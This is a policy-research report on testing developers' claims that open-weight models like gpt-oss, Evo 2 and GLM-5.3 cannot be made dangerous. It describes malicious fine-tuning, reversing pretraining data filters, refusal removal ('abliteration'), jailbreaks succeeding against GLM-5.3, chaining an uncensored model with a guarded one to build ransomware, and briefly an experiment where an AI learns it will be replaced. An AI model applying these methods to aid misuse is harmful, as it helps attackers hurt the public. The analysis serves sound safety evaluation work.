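| High lies above the fine-tuned model's scores | OpenAI's criteria, and the scores of models it places on either side | The Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's system cards | OpenAI classes as High a model that scores no better than the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
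| Rival open models were about as capable | Scores of the same rivals on new, unpublished questions | Outside tests and other developers' safety reports | The rivals do much worse than gpt-oss on most new questions |

OpenAI's seven-figure budget limit for the assumed attacker is less restrictive than it seems. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, according to OpenAI, which would also cost a seven-figure sum, $4.2 million, at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. The assumed attacker therefore differs from a developer mainly in knowledge and data, and the knowledge is getting easier to acquire. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are lowering the skill needed to fine-tune biological models.

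METR also points out that a biology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI assumed could heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and then release the weights. An attacker with far fewer resources could then start from that version, but OpenAI treated this case as outside its threat model. An analyst watching Hugging Face should therefore look for well-funded scientific derivatives as well as those advertised for misuse.

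Malicious fine-tuning improved the biology scores noticeably but barely changed the hacking scores. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to the model's general weakness at long tasks. The model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed. In 74% of attempts, it did not try to use its browser. Since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for such work, the researchers were not surprised that more hacking practice helped little.

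This explanation also gives a reason to expect the result to become outdated. If general weaknesses hold the model back, someone who retrains it to be a better programmer may make it a better hacker without using any hacking data. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, could give early warning of this. The released gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%. A much higher score from a derivative would not refute the inability claim, but it would be a good reason to repeat the hacking tests on it. OpenAI also didn't try further pre-training on the dangerous documents it had filtered out of the original data, though Wallace and colleagues list this as a possible source of further gains.

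People can make gpt-oss more capable by attaching better software to it. Wallace and colleagues mention specialist hacking programs, combinations of different models, and software that divides a task among several agents. None of this changes the weights, so no derivative appears on any hub, and an analyst would have to look for the gains in benchmark results. Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, covers some cyber capabilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of what AI agents can do in biology, could show gains there if testers ran gpt-oss on it with both simple and advanced software.

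Repeated attempts are another way to get more from unchanged weights. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of professional hacking challenges that the model would solve if it had k attempts at each:

success(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt. The exponent α allows for attempts that fail for the same reasons, so that extra attempts help less than they would if each were independent. With their fitted values, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the challenges. Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts for that target:

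k = [ln 0.25 / ln(1 − p)]^(1/α)

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that α is 0.5. Software that doubled the size of ln(1 − p), which for small p roughly doubles the success rate of a single attempt, would cut the number of attempts needed from 367 to about 92. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker could already make hundreds of attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for weaknesses. Against a live system, so many failures would probably expose the attacker. The number of attempts needed is therefore more informative than a single score.

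The inability claim could prove wrong even if gpt-oss and the tools around it never change. OpenAI placed gpt-oss below its High threshold because the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, which was itself classified below High. This reasoning would fail if a trial with real novices showed that a model like o3 gives them substantial help in the laboratory. The scores may also exaggerate the danger, since multiple-choice and written questions do not measure whether a novice can handle cells and viruses by hand. Until OpenAI publishes its thresholds, outsiders can only infer them from how it classifies later models.

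Open models have improved since August 2025. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, and that Kimi K2.5 led in searching and browsing in January 2026. The comparative claim covered only the models available at the time, so these releases don't contradict it. They make gpt-oss less attractive to attackers, who can get a better model for free. But they also give anyone who retrains gpt-oss stronger models to distil from, which could weaken the inability claim.

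Other developers' safety reports may also contain comparable scores. For example, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026) covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology for a Meta model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, as well as in capability, and a model that fits on one GPU has an obvious advantage there. If people who want a dangerous derivative keep choosing gpt-oss over rivals with similar scores, the comparison of scores has left out a difference that matters to them.

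### What surfaced after the release

The most visible sign was gpt-oss-120b's popularity, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million monthly downloads, but none of the five indicators uses that figure. Some of the model's derivatives are more relevant to the indicators. A version that only stops refusing does not test the inability claim, because OpenAI's own test version refused almost nothing and still fell short of High capability. The derivatives worth testing include those fine-tuned on biology or hacking data and those trained for long computer tasks, ideally with scores from before and after the training. A malware sample that used a gpt-oss model is evidence of attempted use, but not of High capability.

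Early community reports were mostly about weaknesses. Some forum users complained that the model did worse on private tests than its benchmark results suggested, and that it made things up. OpenAI had published figures on the second problem at release. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 75% for the hosted o4-mini. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an outside evaluation, measured the larger model's memory use at around 80 gigabytes per GPU and found that the smaller one used 2.6 times less energy per completed answer. Such measurements help establish who can run the model, but not what it could be trained to do.

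A failed attempt by one user is weak evidence that a model is incapable of a task, because a slightly different prompt may succeed. In *GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model*, Guive (2025) described trying to rerun an Anthropic experiment in which an AI system discovers that a manager wants to replace it. A commenter replied that o3 and o4-mini had also been confused about which character they were playing in the original study, and that the researchers had changed the set-up to help them understand the scenario better. The same changes might have helped gpt-oss.

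In August 2025 OpenAI also launched a public red-teaming contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b. Prizes give people a reason to publish the problems they find, which raises v, the probability that a failure becomes public. But the contest covered the smaller model, while OpenAI had run its malicious fine-tuning on the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. The contest also concentrated on behaviour such as deception and cheating on tasks, so contestants could find many such faults without learning whether an attacker with several million dollars could push the larger model past the threshold.

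### No known repeat of the test

A non-exhaustive search of papers posted since October 2025 found no repeat of the malicious fine-tuning test on gpt-oss with 2026 methods. There is also no sign that OpenAI has revised its conclusion. The model card still has its original date and no revision note. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the finding that the fine-tuned model does worse than o3.

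Outsiders would find the test hard to repeat. OpenAI described its training only in outline and withheld the fine-tuned weights to avoid helping attackers. Some of its training data and test questions are also private. An academic group would have to assemble its own data, obtain millions of dollars' worth of computing and compare its results with a threshold that OpenAI has not disclosed. Few groups that publish their work can do this, which keeps v low, so more than a year without a public refutation is only weak evidence for the inability claim. OpenAI still has the data, the tests and the threshold, so it could rerun the experiment with its current methods and publish the new scores without revealing how it obtained them.

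## Evo 2: a claim that dangerous knowledge was never learned

OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss relied on test scores that better training might raise. A developer can make a stronger claim by leaving the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues argue that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". Refusal training only hides knowledge still in the weights. If the knowledge isn't there, someone has to teach it to the model, so the strength of the claim depends on how hard that is. Researchers have now measured this difficulty for several models.

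### A DNA model without the viruses

Evo 2 is a model of DNA. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities. It learned to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Biologists use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful and to generate new stretches of DNA.

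In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, animals and plants. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease.

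Brixi and colleagues offered three results as evidence that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with lab-measured effects. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from such viruses, the output was effectively random. All three tests used the model as released, and they warned that further training for a specific task "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure".

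*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, in March 2026. In a post marking the publication, Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, the developers repeated that the outputs were "effectively random" but did not mention a fine-tuning study that had appeared more than three months earlier.

Arc released Evo 2's training data along with its weights, so anyone can check the premise of the claim by searching the data for the excluded viruses. Such disclosure is unusual; Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit even how much data the developer filtered out. But searching the data won't reveal what the model would learn if someone trained it further on those viruses.

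### Putting the missing data back

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses to test whether this would restore its ability to make predictions about such viruses, including ones it had not seen. They also fine-tuned a control copy on bacteriophages to separate the effect of the missing data from the effect of extra training in general.

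Their first measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts each next letter:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next, and n is the number of letters. A model that guesses evenly among the four letters of DNA scores 4, and a perfect one scores 1.

The second measure tested whether the model could distinguish mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, escape antibodies from mutations that do not. None of the copies had been trained on this virus. The researchers reported an AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random escape mutation above a random non-escape mutation. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they included EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task.

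| Model | Median perplexity on unseen human-infecting viruses | AUROC for antibody escape |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 as released | 3.83 | About 0.5 |
| Control, fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 3.55 | 0.59 |
| EVEscape | Not tested | 0.8 |

The recovery was modest. Perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55, which means the typical probability given to the correct letter rose from about 26% to 28%. The control improved a third as much without being trained on any of the missing viruses. With only 12 genomes in the test set, the remaining difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant. The antibody result is more troubling because the model generalized from some viruses to one it had not been trained on. Even so, EVEscape would have given better predictions.

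Black and colleagues showed that leaving out data does not reliably keep an ability out of reach. This weakens the argument for the inability claim, but it does not show that a modified Evo 2 could help anyone design a dangerous virus. They tested only prediction and did not have the model generate any sequences. They also lacked the computing power to use the full length of DNA that the model can read at once, so they shortened it, which may have reduced the model's performance.

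They doubt that perplexity is the right measure. Someone with harmful aims can tolerate many failures for one success, so a model with a poor average score could still be dangerous. They call for "rule-out" evaluations, tests sensitive enough to show with confidence that a particular harm is absent or very unlikely. Another study of Evo 2, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), found useful information about viruses in the model's internal activity even before fine-tuning. This suggests that the model has learned more than its poor outputs show.

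### How much came back

It is hard to say what share of the lost ability Black and colleagues recovered, because nobody has trained an Evo 2 that includes the viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, point out this gap. With an unfiltered model of the same size, one could calculate:

share recovered = (fine-tuned score − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − filtered score)

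Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from about 0.5 to 0.59. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.6, fine-tuning recovered about 90% of the lost ability. If it would have scored 0.8, as EVEscape does, fine-tuning recovered about 30%. Both scores for an unfiltered Evo 2 are hypothetical, but they show how much the interpretation of the result depends on that score.

Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison for a different kind of model. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering worked, and its effect grew with model size. As the models got bigger, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral mutations. Filtering out some families of viruses had little effect on the model's performance on others. This suggests that a model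 needs data on a particular family and does not simply infer it from related ones, which is encouraging for claims like Arc's.

But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing and took under half a percent of the computing used to train it. Maiwald and colleagues stress that their tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Their cost figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, although they note that most of the relevant protein data is public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

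Filtering does little to stop an attacker with a small budget b and relies mainly on the attacker lacking the data d. Anyone who bases an inability claim on filtering should therefore state which data they assume attackers can get. That is hard to judge from outside. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, warns that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what proprietary or state-controlled datasets would add.

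### Language models that stay ignorant for longer

The best evidence that the effects of filtering can last comes from language models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They searched the training documents for keywords related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back.

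O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, and the models resisted substantially through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

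Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the safeguards the researchers had added to other models after training. This matters for open weights because most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in weapons and should not make it dangerous by accident. Biological models may be less safe in this respect. Maiwald and colleagues recovered part of the lost ability on one of their tests by fine-tuning on data that the filter had allowed.

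O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of the models' training data, is "not a very large amount". Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They base this on the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which the filtered models still resisted, so a full reversal might cost more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing. The questions and documents they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

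A more basic weakness of the filtered models was that they answered questions about biological threats well, much like the unfiltered one, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A user can supply such passages by hand or connect the model to a search engine. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, was enough by itself to block this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage in the prompt.

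It is unclear how much this weakness adds to the danger. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. But human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and a model that knows the field might be too. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models. An inability claim based on filtering should therefore cover the model with search tools as well as the model alone.

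How well filtering works also seems to depend on how much of a subject the developer removes. Casper and colleagues reviewed studies up to early 2026 and concluded that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, but that filtering out niche topics does not. They add that filtering works poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language, and that one attempt at it proved ineffective for gpt-oss. A likely reason niche filtering fails is that a model that knows the surrounding subject needs few examples to fill a narrow gap. Evo 2 seems closer to the niche case, because it was trained on the genomes of bacteriophages and of the animals and plants that the missing viruses infect.

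The comparison is rough, since the studies used different models, filters and tests. Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of filter breadth more directly by removing progressively wider groups of proteins from otherwise identical training data. In a model with 650 million weights, their broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as their narrowest but caused only 1.6 times as much loss of viral ability. The effect of the broadest filter was also easy to undo.

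Developers may be able to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for a model with 1 billion weights and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring the model level with an unfiltered one as after filtering alone. Raising a $100 computing bill twentyfold, to $2,000, would stop few serious attackers. The need for more text could be a bigger obstacle if good material on the dangerous subject is scarce.

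### What a private repetition would leave behind

The weakness in Evo 2's safeguard became public because researchers looked for it and chose to publish. Few people seem to do this work. Two of the Black study's six researchers, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Jaspreet Pannu, had also worked on the original Evo 2 paper, and two others, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, later co-wrote the protein study. Anyone who repeated the work privately would leave no derivative on any hub, so a lack of further reports is weak evidence that nobody has.

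One more download of Evo 2 would not stand out. In March 2026 Arc reported over 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face, more than 88,000 from GitHub and 380 "forks", copies of the code that other people can develop further. Fine-tuning the model is normal science, and Arc's own researchers have done it to design bacteriophages. If a fine-tuning job cost about as much as the protein experiments, a cloud company could hardly distinguish it from thousands of others.

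Access to the data could leave a better trace. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of control for biological data. Most data would stay unrestricted. For data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the provider would log who obtained what and look for anomalies, such as a surge in one user's downloads. For the most hazardous data, researchers would have to work inside a secure facility, which could bar them from taking trained weights out. These logs would be the closest equivalent to the records kept by the host of a closed model. But the rules would apply only to newly created data, so someone who used older public data would not appear in any log. A vaccine researcher's legitimate work might also trigger an alert.

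Companies that make DNA to order already flag requests for sensitive sequences, as Bloomfield and colleagues mention. A flagged order could expose someone trying to turn a model's output into a real virus. But the flag would come very late and would not show which model, if any, the person had used.

The fine-tuning studies could provide a small clue. Black and colleagues withheld their code and some details of their method because of the risk of misuse, but they offer the code on reasonable request, so they know who has asked for it. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models, filtered data or fine-tuning code. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for other researchers to check the results or repeat the tests on newer models.

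As with gpt-oss, legitimate scientific derivatives are probably the most useful ones to watch. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to fine-tune Evo 2 on human viruses and publish the result. Testers could run each derivative on the antibody-escape task and compare its score with the 0.59 that Black and colleagues reached. A score near EVEscape's 0.8 would show that fine-tuning can recover far more than their study found, even if the derivative's makers intended only medical use.

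## Uncensored models: counting variants with refusals removed

Variants with refusals removed are easier to find on a hub than derivatives trained on virology or hacking data, whose makers may say nothing about the data. Makers of uncensored variants usually want to attract people who are tired of refusals, so they put a word such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the model's name. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its refusals cheaply, and software now automates the work. Even an exact count of these variants would be only indirect evidence of what a model can do, although news reports quote the number as a measure of danger. Published counts also differ by a factor of more than two.

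### Why the counts disagree

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 keywords in the names, tags and cards of text-generation models and found 8,608 repositories. Some keywords, such as "uncensored", specifically describe models with refusals removed, but others are broader. A model built for role-play may still refuse dangerous requests, and a model card can contain the word "unlock" for unrelated reasons. The search also misses variants whose makers used none of the keywords.

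Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models that were not labelled as such. Testing every model was impractical because the hub had about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them all on one machine, at ten minutes each, would have taken 13 years. The researchers instead used relationships between models. A model probably has no safeguards if its card doesn't mention any and lists a training dataset full of harmful answers. They started from 1,218 models that they knew to be uncensored, linked 17,104 models and their datasets in a graph, and trained a program to spread the labels along the links. The program marked 11,598 models as uncensored.

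They then tested 84 of these at random, and all 84 were uncensored. With no errors in 84 tries, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 3.5%

That would be about 400 models, so false matches are a small problem for this count. The check does not cover uncensored models that the program missed. The definition is a bigger problem, because Lin and colleagues count any model without safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI published without moderation, so nobody had removed refusals from it.

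On 31 May 2026 NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number of models labelled "abliterated" at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in the Transformer newsletter article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, using three labels. A catalogue of only safety-removed variants lists over 15,000, from more than 3,600 uploaders. That total includes repackaged and compressed copies, and it may include models that are no longer on the hub, because the catalogue also tracks disappearances.

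| Who counted | Number | Date | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Published October 2025 | Any of 18 keywords, including "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Published August 2025 | No safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them |
| NPR | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | One label |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Any of three labels |
| Specialist catalogue | Over 15,000 | Updated hourly | Every variant it has recorded, with compressed copies |

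Uncensored models almost certainly did not become rarer between 2025 and 2026. The counts in the first four rows fall over that period because the later ones use fewer labels.

Compressed copies have a large effect too. More than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's collection use GGUF, a format for compressed models. When a volunteer compresses someone else's variant and uploads it, the count rises by one although no new variant exists. But some makers publish only a compressed version, so leaving out all GGUF repositories would remove some originals. An estimate of the number of distinct variants, D, has to correct for several errors at once:

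D = R(1 − f)(1 − c) / r

Suppose that 10% of the 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's search results hold models that still refuse requests. If half of the rest only copy another variant, and the search caught 80% of all distinct variants, there are about 4,800 distinct variants. If 30% are copies and the search caught 40%, there are about 13,600. These percentages are guesses, since nobody has published good estimates of them, and both sets seem plausible.

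The trend is more reliable than the totals. NPR's figures rose tenfold, while the whole hub grew roughly fourfold, from 700,000 models in mid-2024 to nearly 3 million repositories in 2026. Part of the rise may come from makers switching from older labels to "abliterated". NPR cites research by NCITE, a counter-terrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that "abliterated" models now outnumber those whose makers removed the safeguards in other ways. But a change in labels can hardly account for the whole rise.

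### Willingness and ability

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the variants on requests for help with things like election disinformation, crime and evading regulators. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. To see what such a result means for a safety claim, let w be the share of dangerous requests that a model tries to answer, and a the share of those attempts that are correct and useful. The share of requests that get a useful answer, u, is then:

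u = w × a

Suppose a is 10% both before and after someone removes the refusals. With Sokhansanj's averages for w, the share of useful answers (u) rises from 1.9% to 8%, so the model becomes about four times as helpful to a criminal without becoming more capable. If a is zero, u stays at zero no matter how willing the model becomes.

A claim that a model is safe because it refuses depends on w, and a single working variant with refusals removed on a public hub is enough to refute it. The developer can then no longer make what Goemans and colleagues call a control or trustworthiness argument for that model. An inability claim depends on a and has to cover modified versions of the model. Variants with refusals removed are among the easiest to make, so the developer should have tested something similar before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

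Some developers may test only the model as shipped and count each refusal as a failure. With a refusal rate of about 81%, a model that knew every answer would score about 19%. If someone later removes the refusals and the variant answers correctly, the original model already had the ability, and the developer's claim that it didn't was false at release. If the testers did get past the refusals and the model still failed, a variant refutes the claim only if it does something the original could not do with its refusals bypassed.

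A variant's compliance rate is also a poor guide to its capability. In Sokhansanj's tests, some variants with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as variants with 70 billion. Larger models generally know more, so two variants with the same compliance rate can differ greatly in the quality of their answers. A tally of uncensored models that counts a small chatbot and a very large model as one entry each doesn't show this difference.

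For some models the count matters less because the original's refusals are so easy to bypass that an attacker could do without a variant. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of attempts.

A weak model that complies with harmful requests can still be useful when combined with a stronger one that refuses them. Sokhansanj cites a team that had an uncensored model write basic malware, then used a more capable model, with its safeguards intact, to develop it into ransomware. This attack would still work even if the uncensored model couldn't write ransomware on its own.

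### What removal does to a model's skills

Most published measurements show that models lose some ability along with their refusals. One comparison of several removal tools found the largest effects in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the change ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8 (from roughly 71% to 52%), depending on the tool and the model.

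Another test used a ready-made variant of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that people had downloaded about 216,000 times. The variant's maker called it a crude proof of concept.

| Test | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| TruthfulQA, with one correct option | 40.3% | 34.5% |
| TruthfulQA, with several correct options | 58.3% | 51.4% |

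The MMLU difference is small enough to be noise. The TruthfulQA drop is bigger, but it may not be a loss of knowledge. The questions are about common misconceptions, and *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the false answers are often catchier than the true ones. A model that has come to prefer familiar wording will choose the myth that swallowed gum takes seven years to digest. The post uses a version of the test with only two options, because with more options a model can sometimes spot the true one just by how different it looks from the rest.

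None of these tests covers laboratory work or hacking, so removing refusals could affect dangerous skills more or less than the skills tested. Testers should allow for these losses when a variant fails at a task, but not when it succeeds. If a popular uncensored model gives a wrong answer on a dangerous task, the original may have had the skill, and removing its refusals may have damaged it. A fair test of a claim that the original can't do something needs the least damaged variant available, or one that the testers have made carefully themselves.

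### The terrorism benchmark

In 2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism piloted a benchmark that tried to measure willingness and usefulness separately. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 terrorist misuses of AI that the organisation had listed. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, and gave a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

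Two of the 27 models were safety-removed variants that anyone could download from a public hub. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. This agrees with Sokhansanj's result and confirms that refusals offer little protection once someone has removed them. But the benchmark counts an answer as compliant even if the model gives a warning before supplying the content, and neither percentage measures whether the content was correct.

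To judge usefulness, the organisation compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results, and nine gave accurate, practical instructions. Only two of the models lacked their safeguards, so at least 13 of the 15 and at least seven of the nine still had them. This result would be more worrying than a compliance rate of 100% for a developer that had claimed its model was incapable in one of these areas, because it concerns what the answers contain. It does not show that a novice could carry out the instructions.

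Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to try removing its own model's refusals before release and to publish the results. It knew of no developer that had done this for a major release. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, published almost a year earlier, came close.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's *Content Policy* prohibits material made for breaking into or damaging computer systems, or that tries to produce or spread malicious code. The policy is less clear about a variant without refusals, which can write malware but whose maker may have wanted it for fiction or security research.

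In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a variant of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. According to Stokel-Walker, in November the same uploader still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another GLM-5.3 variant, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other uploaders still offered models marketed for offensive hacking. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative claimed to have tested it by having it write working ransomware and keyloggers. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

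The inconsistency probably arises because models that nobody reports stay up. Hugging Face acts on reports from users and doesn't search for such models itself, according to Lin and colleagues. Anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion, as Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains. The hub has handled tools for making fake sexual images in much the same way. It removed some after journalists wrote about them in 2025, but many others were still there a year later, as were the accounts of most of the users involved, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

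Supporters of taking these variants down from hubs can concede that determined criminals will strip a model's refusals themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this is still different from offering the finished product to everybody. Someone acting on impulse, or with little technical skill, may never look beyond the largest hub. NCITE's Samuel Hunter also worries that some variants respond to a plan for a bomb in an enthusiastic tone, which could encourage a lonely person to go further.

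One argument against removing uncensored models from hosting platforms is that people who work in security have legitimate uses for them. NPR mentions police who simulate terrorist attacks and researchers who study cybercrime. In July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse an attack on its own systems using leading models through commercial APIs, but this did not work, according to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). Forensic work involves sending a model large amounts of real attack data, which can look very much like misuse. Boudier advises companies to prepare an open model on their own machines. That is a strong argument for open weights but a weaker one for hosting every uncensored variant, since a company could use an original model that tolerates such requests or make a private variant.

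The developer of one removal tool also argues on political grounds that a few companies should not decide what everyone may ask, and that powerful people will have unrestricted models anyway. This is a reason for the public to have such models somewhere, but it doesn't oblige a particular hub to host those that uploaders advertise for breaking into computers.

### Where removed variants go

The rules depend largely on what a model is for, so an uploader can often avoid trouble by giving a model "for offensive hacking" a neutral name and description, without changing its weights. If Hugging Face enforced its policy strictly against certain words, the keyword counts would fall even if nobody stopped making variants. Lin and colleagues' method would still find some variants through their parent models and training data, but only if uploaders kept declaring that information.

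Some models would move elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in 2025 that after Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Those models went to a bigger hub, where journalists could count them, but models that leave the biggest hub have to go somewhere smaller. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified, or about 3,800, had already spread to five other platforms.

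A members-only file-sharing site suggests what a less visible place would look like. New members need an invitation or a successful application, and they earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model of which only one copy exists. On 30 November 2026 the site's catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them with refusals removed, according to a post on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers. The site has hidden nothing so far, since its catalogue is public and all the original repositories were still open on Hugging Face the next day. It is also tiny compared with the hub, which has thousands of variants. But its members are preparing for removals, and so is the tool developer, who told NPR of plans to keep the software available if hubs take the variants down.

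Losing track of a typical variant would hardly affect an inability claim, because a tester can make a similar variant. The exceptions are variants also trained on hacking or biology data, which may have gained new abilities. Makers who advertise such abilities are the most likely to break the hub's rules. Deleting their variants without a record lowers v, the chance that a failure of the claim becomes public.

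Hugging Face could avoid much of this loss by keeping a copy of each removed model for vetted testers and publishing the name of its base model and the date and reason for its removal. It could also publish the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that others could recognise an exact copy elsewhere. The specialist catalogue already stores hashes for the variants it lists. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so researchers would have to compare the weights themselves to recognise an altered copy.

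## GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3: the same base model gains new abilities

Further training can give a model new skills, while removing its refusals rarely does. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of two models built on the same base, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. With further training, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer.

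In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute recorded GLM-5.3 writing exploits that could run an attacker's code inside a web browser's engine. The model did so on seven of 41 test problems. If Z.ai had claimed in June that nobody could turn GLM-5.2 into a model with this ability, the tests published in June and July would have seemed to support the claim. Z.ai is not known to have made an inability claim about GLM-5.2.

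### Early tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June. SecureWorld's *Alert* gives the date as 13 June, while *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives it as 16 June. CAISI is the AI testing centre of NIST, the US standards agency.

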